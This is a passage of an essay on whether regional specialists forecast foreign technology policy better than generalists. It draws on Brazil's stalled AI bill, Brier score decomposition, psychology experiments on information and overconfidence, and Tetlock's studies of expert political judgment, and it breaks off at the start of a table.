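# Does Regional Expertise Improve Forecasts of Foreign Technology Policy?

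## What regional expertise is and how forecasts are scored

Regional expertise is command of a country's language together with long study of its politics, institutions and history. Governments and research institutes pay for it partly because they hope it will help them predict what other states will do, including in technology policy. Technology policy covers whatever a state does to promote, restrict, buy or regulate a technology, including laws, subsidies, export controls and procurement. Testing whether people who know a country well forecast its technology policy better than people who do not requires specifying what the specialists have that others lack, then scoring both groups' forecasts by the same rule.

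### One question, three forecasters

Brazil's general bill on artificial intelligence (AI) is a good test case. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. According to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a note by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed a timetable with the rapporteur, the deputy who drafts the committee's opinion. The opinion was due on 19 May 2026 and the vote on 27 May. Neither happened on time, and by 21 August the Chamber had no date for a vote. Suppose that at the end of August a foreign ministry asked three people whether Brazil would enact a general AI law before 1 July 2027.

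The regional specialist has been reading the Brazilian press. On 9 June, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported Motta's reasons for not voting that week: the rapporteur had not finished, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). In early August, the committee's text was still missing, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). The specialist also knows that if the Chamber changes the bill substantially, the Senate must vote on it again, so a "yes" needs more steps than the phrase "awaiting a vote" suggests.

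A topic specialist knows AI regulation across countries but may not know Portuguese. This person would see from Covington's *Key votes expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024) that the Brazilian bill follows the European Union's AI Act, and would expect disputes over copyright, disclosure of training data and the choice of regulator. The choice of regulator is under debate in Brazil, where the government sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025 to make the data protection authority the coordinator. The topic specialist might also notice that Brazil's medical council and telecoms regulator have already issued AI rules. Those rules could reduce the pressure on Congress to act or give it something to copy, and knowing AI law is not enough to tell which.

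The generalist, who has no special training in either Brazil or AI, looks for similar cases to estimate a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. A base rate can be used as a forecast without special knowledge. Here it might be the share of stalled Brazilian bills that become law within ten months of an election. For the current bill, Covington's lawyers recorded five deadline extensions before the Senate committee reported it. CoinGeek's *Brazilian parliament suspends vote on digital assets regulations bill until October* describes an earlier bill that the Chamber also shelved until after a presidential election. In Europe, Schoenegger (2021), in *Passing of the AI Act*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus when the EU's law would pass. The question opened in December 2021 and resolved 29 months later, in May 2024.

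The weak point is that the forecaster has to decide what counts as a bill "of a given kind". This bill could plausibly be compared with bills that one house passed unanimously, bills that the president supports, or bills that Congress has shelved over an election, and these groups may well have different rates. Picking the right group takes some of the local knowledge that the method was supposed to do without.

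None of the three forecasts can be scored until someone defines what counts as "yes". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025) required a binding national measure with an effective date between 1 May and 31 December 2025. Drafts and consultations did not count, and a law firm's public tracker was used to settle disagreements between sources. The Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* required both chambers to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or Congress to override a veto. Specialists often write less precisely. Barbieri Advogados, another Brazilian law firm, expected in *Brazil’s AI Act* that a bill which missed the August 2026 window would "most likely" slip to 2027. That is a sensible reading of the calendar, but nobody can score it, because "most likely" could mean 55 per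 cent or 95, and a bill that slips to 2027 may pass in March, in November or not at all.

### The parts of regional expertise

The US Department of Defense made the fullest official attempt to grade regional expertise in *Management of DoD Language and Regional Proficiency Capabilities* (2007). This instruction set out six levels, from "pre-novice" to "expert", based on years of work on a region, experience of living there and command of a language. Someone at level 2, with one or two years' experience, can identify important events but cannot explain why they occurred or what might follow. A level 3 professional typically has two to four years' experience, and the cultural experience of someone who has lived in the region for at least a year. An expert, at level 5, typically has more than seven years' experience and near-native command of a language, and "anticipates problems or issues".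 The scale therefore treats foresight as a result of seniority, but its descriptions don't require anyone to make forecasts that are later checked. The department replaced the instruction with *Management of the Defense Language, Regional Expertise, and Culture (LREC) Program* (2016).

People can have one part of regional expertise without the others, which a single scale doesn't show, and the parts serve quite different purposes in forecasting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Language, Regional Expertise, and Culture Capability Identification, Planning, and Sourcing* (2023) has planners specify the parts separately. Language has its own scale from 0 to 5, with separate ratings for listening, reading, speaking and writing. Regional knowledge includes identifying the key players and the local structures of power. Building networks of contacts is a separate competency.

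Forecasters who know a country's language can learn earlier what people there are saying. Anyone who read Portuguese could read Motta's explanation of 9 June, while TozziniFreire's English note, which covered the missed timetable and the reasons for it, came out ten weeks later. That head start is a real advantage on a question that closes in July but a small one on a question that closes next year, because by then outsiders have the same information.

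Knowledge of institutions helps a forecaster judge how much a piece of news matters. For example, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a scholars' draft of an AI law. DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, explains that such drafts sometimes feed directly into official bills and sometimes lead nowhere for years, as happened with a privacy draft that scholars wrote in 2005 at a government office's request. A forecaster who knows this should be less sure that an AI law was close than a newcomer, who could easily have taken the draft as a sign that it was.

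Contacts supply unpublished information, above all what the people in charge intend, but what they intend does not always happen. In the spring of 2026, the best possible sources on the Brazilian bill were the Chamber's president and the rapporteur, who had agreed on 27 May as the date for it. A specialist with a friend in either office would have heard that date in good faith and might have given it a 90 per cent probability.

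Time in the country is the hardest part of regional expertise to define. It probably helps by strengthening the other three parts and by giving forecasters a sense of what is normal, such as how little a legislature gets done before an election. It is also the easiest part to count, which may be why official scales rely on it.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether experts can forecast tend to run three questions together.

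One question is whether specialists beat a mindless benchmark, usually chance or the base rate. Chance means spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes, or guessing at random. The base rate is much harder to beat, because most proposals fail and most governments carry on as before, so predicting "no change" is right most of the time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers of Philip Tetlock's earlier project on expert judgment confused the two. Specialists in that project had trouble beating base rates on policy changes, among other things, which is a much less damning result than doing no better than chance, or "dart-tossing chimps".

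Another question is whether specialists beat informed generalists. A specialist may beat the base rate easily and still add nothing to what a careful outsider gets from a few English-language law firm notes. This comparison matters most to anyone deciding whom to hire, since the outsider is the alternative. The answer depends heavily on who qualifies as a specialist. Tetlock and colleagues had no test of competence to give their forecasters, so they counted people as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. They call this definition crude. It does not require language skills or residence in the region, so someone can meet it through topic expertise alone.

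The last question is whether specialists understand a country better without forecasting it better. Tetlock and colleagues expect that people who are good at putting events in historical context will often fail to turn that insight into accurate forecasts, because the causes are too opaque. A Brazil specialist might explain exactly why the vote of 27 May fell through, name the clauses in dispute and the deputies who object to them, and still be no better than anyone else at predicting when the vote will happen. That understanding can help a foreign government decide whom to talk to and what a compromise might look like, but a fluent explanation is easy to mistake for skill at forecasting.

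### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster stated and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the Brazilian bill a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it passes in time and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

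Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero only when p equals q, so both hedging and overstating confidence worsen the score on average.

The same algebra splits a whole record into parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. For each group, let p be the stated probability, q the share of its events that happened, and w the group's share of all the forecasts; let ȳ be the share of events that happened overall. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the result in a few lines:

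Brier = Σ w(p − q)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ w(q − ȳ)²

In words, Brier = calibration error + uncertainty − discrimination.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and the first term measures the mismatch. If events that a forecaster puts at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, those forecasts add nothing to the term. Overconfidence, which means stating probabilities more extreme than one's record justifies, adds a lot. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. It equals the score of a person who gives the overall frequency of the events as the forecast for every question. Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, is skill at giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The formula groups forecasts by stated probability and measures discrimination by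 how much the frequency of events differs between groups.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecaster beats the base rate only if discrimination is larger than calibration error. Good calibration alone is easy to achieve, because repeating the overall frequency on every question gives perfect calibration but no discrimination, as *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, calls the well-calibrated forecaster who discriminates poorly a "fence sitter".

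*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the discrimination term ignores direction. A forecaster who is always certain and always wrong gets full marks for discrimination, and the penalty appears as a calibration error of 1. Published scores are also not always directly comparable, because some papers, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), add up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, "no" as well as "yes". This doubles the score on a yes/no question, so 0.21 on one scale is 0.42 on the other.

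### Ten measures

Suppose a foreign government proposes ten technology measures and its legislature adopts three. A generalist who gives each measure a 0.3 probability of adoption scores 0.21. A specialist studies the proposals and judges four likely to pass and six unlikely. The legislature adopts two of the four and one of the six. The table compares the specialist's scores when these judgments are expressed as bold probabilities and as modest ones.

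| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 for four, 0.05 for six | 0.0892 | 0.21 | 0.0267 | 0.2725 |
| 0.5 for four, 0.17 for six | about 0 | 0.21 | 0.0267 | about 0.183 |

The specialist has real knowledge, since half of the "likely" measures passed, against one in six of the others, a difference no one could infer from the base rate. But with forecasts of 0.95 for the "likely" measures and 0.05 for the others, the specialist does worse than the generalist, and even worse than someone who says 0.5 for every measure and scores 0.25. Nearly all of the specialist's penalty comes from the two "likely" measures that failed and the "unlikely" one that passed, each of which adds 0.9025 to the total before averaging. Overconfidence worsens the score by more than three times as much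 as the knowledge improves it.

The specialist could have exaggerated somewhat and still beaten the generalist. With the same sorting, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1 score 0.202, which is better than the generalist's score, but 0.8 and 0.1 score 0.222, which is worse. However, 0.5 and 0.17 are the right numbers only in hindsight. To know beforehand that "likely" means about half the time, a specialist needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and few people keep one. The generalist's 0.3 also benefits a little from hindsight, since nobody knew in advance that three measures would pass.

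Ten questions are also far too few to judge a forecaster. If the legislature had adopted three of the four likely measures and none of the six unlikely ones, the bold specialist would have scored 0.0925, better than the modest one's score of about 0.117. Their forecasts would have been the same as before, but the bold specialist's overconfidence would have looked like skill.

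## Laboratory evidence on knowledge, accuracy and confidence

In the example of the ten measures, the bold specialist knew more than the generalist but scored worse because the specialist's probabilities were too extreme. Psychologists have studied for decades when experience gives people sound judgment and how extra knowledge affects their confidence, though hardly any of their subjects were predicting what a foreign government would do. But experimenters can vary how much people know while keeping the question the same, which isn't possible when studying specialists' actual careers.

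### When experience leads to sound intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in their influential paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when experts' feelings of certainty deserve trust. The two psychologists held opposite views of experts and expected to disagree, but found that they mostly agreed. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, which was usually enough. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew who would do well. He still felt certain even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless as predictions.

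They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

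This sort of intuition requires an environment regular enough that what people observe reliably predicts what happens next. People must also have the chance to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The outcomes can still be uncertain. Poker meets both conditions, because good bets make money over many hands even though any one of them may lose.

When either condition fails, experience can still make people confident. Kahneman and Klein argue that people have no inner signal to tell a sound intuition from a bad one, and that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, whatever its quality. For example, a Brazil specialist may feel better informed after reading five articles that agree, even though all five rely on one remark by the Chamber's president.

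Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated expertise", in which a professional is skilled at one task and unskilled at a related one. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments about a conflict, but feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", so they can carry confidence earned on the former into the latter. Asking whether specialists can forecast is therefore too general, since the same person may be good at some forecasts and bad at others. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but appears only under specifiable conditions.

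Kahneman and Klein are less convincing when they place long-term political forecasting, along with picking stocks, in a "zero-validity environment", where nothing observable helps predict outcomes. They infer that history is too complex to forecast mainly because the experts in Tetlock's project did no better than newspaper readers. They may be right, but if they infer unpredictability from the experts' failure, they can't also use it as an independent explanation of that failure. Whether a bill will pass by next July is also a much narrower question than what a country will be like in twenty years.

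### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth studied the same problem by looking at feedback. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for feeling patients' tongues and diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. The predictions always came true because the physician's hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to predict. The two match in a kind environment, apart from random error, and differ systematically in a wicked one. For example, a personnel manager who hires only people with high test scores never finds out how the low scorers would have done. If the local university lowers its admission standards and the manager doesn't notice, the lessons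 learned from earlier applicants no longer apply to the new ones. If the firm gives its recruits excellent mentors, their success is weaker evidence about the test than the manager thinks.

People who study foreign governments face all three problems. They see the policies that officials announce but few of those dropped in private, so they may overestimate how often a plan becomes policy. A new leader can change how decisions are made while the institutions keep their names. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a specialist warns of an export ban and their government negotiates to prevent it, the absence of a ban doesn't show that the warning was wrong. More experience won't necessarily correct these errors, because it can mean more of the same unrepresentative cases. This is a problem for official scales that grade regional expertise largely by years of work.

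An environment can change without being wicked. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can learn a pattern of change, such as the seasons, if they experience it. Annual budgets and legislative sessions are plausible political equivalents.

### What more information does to confidence

From 1978 to 1986, Richards Heuer wrote articles for CIA analysts about psychological experiments relevant to their work, and he later collected the articles in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). One chapter, *Do You Really Need More Information?*, challenges the assumption that analysts make errors mainly because they lack information.

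The oldest of the main examples is Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment. Thirty-two psychologists with varying amounts of experience read a case file on a relatively normal person in four parts, each covering a period of the person's life. After each part, they answered 25 questions about his or her personality, to which Oskamp had the answers. Their confidence rose strongly as they read on, but their accuracy hardly improved.

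Paul Slovic described the best-known experiment in a 1973 talk to investors, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Eight expert horse-race handicappers looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each chose the five he would most want to know, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. The researchers gave them real data from 40 past races, with the identifying details removed, and each handicapper predicted every race four times, using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 variables. Average accuracy was the same with 40 variables as with five. Three handicappers got worse, two got better and three stayed about the same. Their confidence matched their accuracy when they had five variables, but all eight became more confident as they received more.

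This is thin evidence for such a famous result. Slovic was reporting on an unfinished study of eight handicappers, and the CIA chapter cites his report as an unpublished manuscript. The flat accuracy is also less surprising than it sounds, because the handicappers had first picked the variables they considered most useful. That does not explain why the later variables made them so much more confident.

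Tsai, Klayman and Hastie found the same pattern in three further studies (*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, 2008). The psychologist Art Markman gives the figures for one of them in *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). Experts on college football predicted the winners of games from performance statistics, without knowing which teams were playing. They began with six measures for each team and received six more at a time, up to 30. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 67 per cent and their average confidence from 68 to 79 per cent.

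The extra measures did help a little, then. A rough calculation shows what happened to the benefit. If every expert had stated the average confidence for every pick, the formula (p − q)² + q(1 − q), with confidence as p and accuracy as q, would give these Brier scores:

With 6 measures: (0.68 − 0.63)² + 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.2356

With 30 measures: (0.79 − 0.67)² + 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.2355

The experts got better at picking winners, but their overconfidence cancelled out the whole gain. If they had stated 67 per cent confidence at the end, they would have scored about 0.221. This only illustrates the size of the effect, because real forecasters vary their confidence from game to game.

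In these experiments, more information left accuracy about the same or slightly better, but it can also make predictions worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) reports four experiments in which people predicted the results of professional basketball games. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half the participants also saw the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident but made participants' predictions less accurate, because people relied less on the statistics and tended to pick familiar teams even when those teams were unlikely to win. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped. This is the most worrying result for regional expertise, because names allow people to use their background knowledge. A specialist who knows a bill's sponsor well might likewise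 give too little weight to how rarely such bills pass.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people's confidence exceeds their accuracy because they do not allow for their limited ability to use extra information. Slovic reports one such limit in the extract from the talk that Big Al (2020) reposted as *Study of Horse Handicappers*. When handicappers judged the same race twice, their rankings changed more if they had more variables to consider. This inconsistency may have offset some of the benefit of the extra data. People also overestimate how much information they are using. Heuer's chapter describes stock analysts who predicted the prices of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed each factor. Statistical models fitted to their predictions described their reasoning better than they did, and showed that they relied on only a few factors. At least eight studies had tested such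 self-descriptions, including one on the future growth of poor countries.

### Contrary and newer results

*The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013) found that people disposed to look for evidence against their own views collected more information before making estimates, and that those who collected more performed better. People in this study had some control over how much information they gathered, whereas Slovic and Tsai's team gave participants fixed amounts. People who choose to look further may also differ from others in ways that make them better forecasters, so the result doesn't prove that giving everyone more information would help.

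Heuer's chapter reports a finding that seems to point the other way. Medical students who stressed thorough data collection made less accurate diagnoses than average, apparently because forming a hypothesis first makes the search more efficient. The chapter's distinction between kinds of information helps reconcile the two results. More detail about factors already under consideration, or news about factors that don't matter, mainly raises confidence. Learning which factors matter, or reading one of them correctly, can improve a forecast. For the Brazilian bill, a tenth article on the copyright dispute would add little, but a single sentence explaining that an amended bill must go back to the Senate could make the forecast more accurate.

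The closest laboratory comparison between local and foreign forecasters concerns football. *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions* (Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds, 2011) compared Turkish and English students' predictions of English matches. The Turkish students knew very little about English football and chose teams whose name or city was familiar, yet they did about as well as the knowledgeable English students. Familiarity helped because clubs that foreigners have heard of tend to be good. It may be a less reliable guide to legislation, because a bill may be famous abroad for being controversial, and the controversy may stop it from passing.

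Later studies looked at how much detail people put into their predictions. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments with 10,895 participants on 724 professional games. People who also predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting more general outcomes, such as who would win. Kwanho Suk and colleagues examined 1.9 billion bets. People who bet on the exact score were worse at predicting the result than people who bet on the result alone, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better*. Bettors choose their bets, so the two groups may have differed to begin with, but Suk's team also found the effect in the laboratory. If the effect extends to politics, a ministry should ask its specialists whether a law will pass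 before asking what it will contain.

### Which technology policy questions should reward expertise

Some technology policy decisions are regular and others are not. A country may pass only one general AI law in a specialist's working life. The specialist may wait years to learn whether a forecast was right and, where leaders deliberate in secret, may never learn why they decided as they did. Heuer's chapter describes the same problem in intelligence work, where even analysts who learn that an event they foresaw has happened seldom know whether it happened for the reasons they gave. Committees, budgets and consultations, however, follow calendars, and their results are often public. The table applies Kahneman and Klein's conditions to some typical questions. The last column is an inference from those conditions, since none of the experiments tested such questions.

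| Question about a foreign country | Similar cases to learn from | When the answer comes | Should expertise help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the committee report the bill by its deadline? | Many each session | Weeks or months | Yes |
| Will the ministry issue its draft rule in final form this year? | Several a year, where drafts are public | Months | Yes |
| Will the next budget raise chip subsidies? | One a year for each programme | Within a year | Probably |
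| Will the leadership impose a new export ban? | A few each decade | Without warning, or never | Only slightly, unless reliable signs precede such bans |
| Will the country lead the world in AI in ten years? | Almost none | Ten years, with disputes about the result | Very little |

Even when expertise helps, a specialist may not forecast better than a generalist. If committees miss most of their deadlines, for example, an outsider can count the misses and use the base rate. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgment with simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in only eight. The specialist's advantage should therefore be greatest where a pattern exists but outsiders can't easily see or count it, such as in the wording a ministry uses when it is about to drop a proposal.

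### How far the experiments carry over

Heuer thought that the laboratory findings applied well outside the laboratory. In another chapter of the CIA book, he argues that most of the subjects were experts in their own fields, including physicians and stock analysts, and that their tasks resembled their normal work. This is a fair answer to the complaint that psychologists only study undergraduates. It is less persuasive for technology policy, because a handicapper sees dozens of finished races in an experiment, while a policy specialist may wait years for one comparable result.

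A bigger problem is that Slovic, Oskamp and Tsai's team tested the same people with less information and then with more, and did not compare experts with outsiders. A handicapper who gains nothing from the fortieth variable may still use the first five far better than a novice, and knowing which five to ask for is a form of expertise. Similarly, a China specialist might gain little from another month of reading and still forecast much better than a generalist.

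The tasks were also too short for participants to study a new fact, discuss it or check it against old cases. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuitive judgment, but a specialist with a week to prepare a forecast can look up the procedure and work through the remaining steps. A specialist who knows the language may also find a decisive fact that outsiders don't have, which is different from adding a thirty-first statistic to thirty similar ones.

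The finding about confidence probably applies to regional specialists better than the finding about accuracy does. It appeared among psychologists, handicappers and football experts, and its likely causes, such as people forgetting how few factors they use, are not specific to sport or medicine. Regional specialists take in new information every working day, and few ever see their forecasts scored for accuracy.

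## Tetlock's long-run record of specialists' forecasts

Philip Tetlock, then a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to measure the accuracy of political specialists' forecasts. He began collecting them in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and continued for almost twenty years. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

### How the study worked

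Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on political and economic trends for a living. He asked them about regions and subjects inside and outside their own fields, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Tetlock has also put the number at about 28,000. Both figures probably describe the same data, because a typical question had three possible outcomes and each needed its own probability.

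Forecasters divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question. Collins gives examples in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or GDP growth might be below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or higher. The forecasters typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field.

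Tetlock counted an expert on one region as a specialist for forecasts about that region and as a "dilettante" for forecasts about events elsewhere, so the same people could appear on both sides of the main comparison. This is a good design because the two groups have similar education and interest in politics and differ mainly in what they know about the case. But it doesn't isolate regional expertise, because some of the experts specialized in subjects rather than regions.

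Tetlock also scored forecasts from undergraduates and several mechanical rules. The simplest rule gave each of the three outcomes the same probability. Others used base rates or extended the recent trend in each case. The most elaborate were statistical models that predicted each variable from earlier data.

### Specialists, dilettantes and students

In Tetlock's study, specialists forecasting in their own fields did about as well as dilettantes. In his *New Yorker* review *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand reports that specialists were not significantly more reliable than non-specialists about the region they studied. Tetlock concluded that the predictive value of additional knowledge diminishes "disconcertingly quickly". He counted area specialists among those with no advantage in forecasting over "attentive readers of the New York Times".

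The newspaper reader said to match the specialists is partly a figure of speech, since the people who matched them were other professionals, whom Tetlock and colleagues later described as "highly-educated generalists". The Berkeley undergraduates did far worse, a result that Collins thinks most commentary on the book overlooks. A ministry could reasonably conclude that a good Argentina analyst can handle a question about Brazil, but not that anyone who is free can.

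Forecasting skill also seems to depend more on the person than on the field. According to Steve LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, people who forecast well in their own fields tended to forecast well outside them too. If so, a record of accurate forecasts on any subject may be a better qualification than a career spent studying the country in question.

The table gives overall scores from the book, as listed in Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Higher scores are better, and the average human forecaster scores zero.

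| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Base rates from the recent past (two versions) | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | −0.01 |
| Human forecasters | 0 |
| Base rates that include the period being forecast | 0 |
| Continuation of the recent trend (bold and cautious versions) | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| Statistical models | 0.07 |

The forecasters beat the base rates available at the time, only tied with base rates calculated with hindsight, and lost to the assumption that recent trends would continue. The statistical models explained 47 per cent of the variation in outcomes on average, while even the best forecasters struggled to explain more than 20 per cent. But such models need a long series of comparable data, which exists for GDP growth but not for votes on AI laws.

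The book gives no reason to think that policy forecasts are an exception. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner found virtually no evidence that experts predict policy shifts within a regime any better or worse than they predict economic or military outcomes.

Tetlock (2007), *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, a summary of a public talk, credits regional experts with the most accurate forecasts of how the Iraq War would go. At the time of the talk, they were predicting that Iraq would split into Kurdish, Shia and Sunni areas, but the country has not broken up. Two forecasts are too few to establish a track record, but these show that one accurate forecast gives a government little reason to trust the next.

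Specialist knowledge did more for confidence than for accuracy, as it had in the laboratory. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90 per cent sure of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time. On a yes/no question, the expected Brier score for such forecasts is:

(0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.25

The experts scored the same as someone who said 50 per cent every time. They did know something, because a person who gave the same events 70 per cent would have earned a better score of 0.21, but their overconfidence cancelled out that advantage.

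LeCompte reports that forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and that specialists did this more than dilettantes. This error is to be expected from people who see many plans announced but few of the private decisions to drop them.

### Were they no better than chance?

The World Bank blog post *(Not) predicting the future* repeats Menand's line that people who study the state of the world are "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys". The British politician Michael Gove cited Tetlock's book during the Brexit debate as grounds for doubting experts. Tetlock rejects this reading, although he helped to popularise the image of the dart-throwing chimpanzee. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he and Gardner wrote that the average expert was "only a bit better" than the chimpanzee.

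The dart-throwing chimpanzee in Tetlock's book represents a rule that gives every outcome equal probability, which is cautious and surprisingly hard to beat. If a forecast is scored by adding the squared errors for three possible outcomes, lower scores are better and equal probabilities always score 0.67. Picking one outcome at random and declaring it certain, which is closer to throwing a dart, would score 1.33 on average. A forecaster who gives a favourite outcome 80 per cent and the others 10 per cent each scores 0.06 when the favourite occurs and 1.46 when it doesn't. This forecaster's favourites must occur about 57 per cent of the time to match the equal-probability score, whereas random picks would be right 33 per cent of the time. Experts could therefore pick the right outcome much more often than chance and still score no better than the chimpanzee.

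The choice of questions also made experts look worse. The economist Bryan Caplan points out on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock left out questions that specialists would find "dumb", which removed the subjects on which they agree and are probably right. This is a fair objection to sweeping claims about expertise, but it matters less to a government, which rarely pays a specialist to answer questions on which all specialists agree.

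### One big theory or many small ones

Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference to the forecasters' accuracy, and the more famous experts did slightly worse. How people reasoned mattered most. Tetlock described two styles of reasoning, using names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most events with one big theory and readily call things certain or impossible. "Foxes" combine many smaller ideas, look for exceptions and qualify their predictions.

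On the scale in the table above, foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, so the popular claim about chimpanzees is true of the hedgehogs. Foxes were more accurate inside their own fields than outside them, but hedgehogs were less accurate inside theirs. Specialists and dilettantes may therefore have tied because specialist knowledge helped foxes and harmed hedgehogs, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

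Hedgehogs' long-term forecasts in their own fields were especially weak. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that people with a strong need for firm answers were particularly likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on such forecasts. Tetlock's explanation in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* is that such experts use their knowledge selectively to justify more and more extreme predictions. For example, a China specialist who attributes every technology rule to the Communist Party's fear of losing control can always find supporting evidence, and each new example makes the specialist more confident in making another bold forecast.

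Forecasters, especially hedgehogs, changed their minds too little when they were wrong. Tetlock calculated how far they should have shifted after each result, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Hedgehogs made 19 per cent of the required change when events went against them and 80 per cent when events went their way. Foxes made 59 and 60 per cent. A hedgehog who was wrong as often as right could therefore grow steadily more confident.

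Foxes were more prone than hedgehogs to inflate their probabilities when they imagined detailed scenarios. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked about many detailed ways in which it might or might not happen. The detailed probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes. After foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level. Imagining scenarios also inflated specialists' probabilities more than dilettantes', perhaps because specialists can picture more ways for something to happen. Someone who knows six ways the Brazilian bill could become law may overestimate the chance that it will.

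Hedgehogs made some of the best long-range forecasts, including one of the civil war in Yugoslavia, but they also raised many false alarms. Adrian Tschoegl, who once forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank's clients, and his co-author argue that clients consult hedgehogs to learn the range of possible outcomes. This is a good reason to listen to several hedgehogs, if they disagree with one another.

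### Bombs and borders over 25 years

Tetlock's main study covered forecasts of one to five years. In 1988 and 1997, he also asked small groups for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, which nobody could fully score until 2022. Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen published the results in 2023.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups forecast whether each of 21 candidates would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with at least one verifiable test explosion. Nearly all the candidates were countries with a current or abandoned weapons programme or a plausible capacity to build a bomb. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes, such as Quebec leaving Canada or a new border between Russia and Ukraine.

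Participants classified themselves. In 1988, the proliferation specialists were the four who said a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, the researchers asked people to claim expertise only if they had written on the topic. Eleven claimed expertise in proliferation and nine in borders and secession, and some people may have counted as both. The table shows the Brier scores.

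| Forecast | Always predict no change | Use the base rate | Other forecasters | Specialists |
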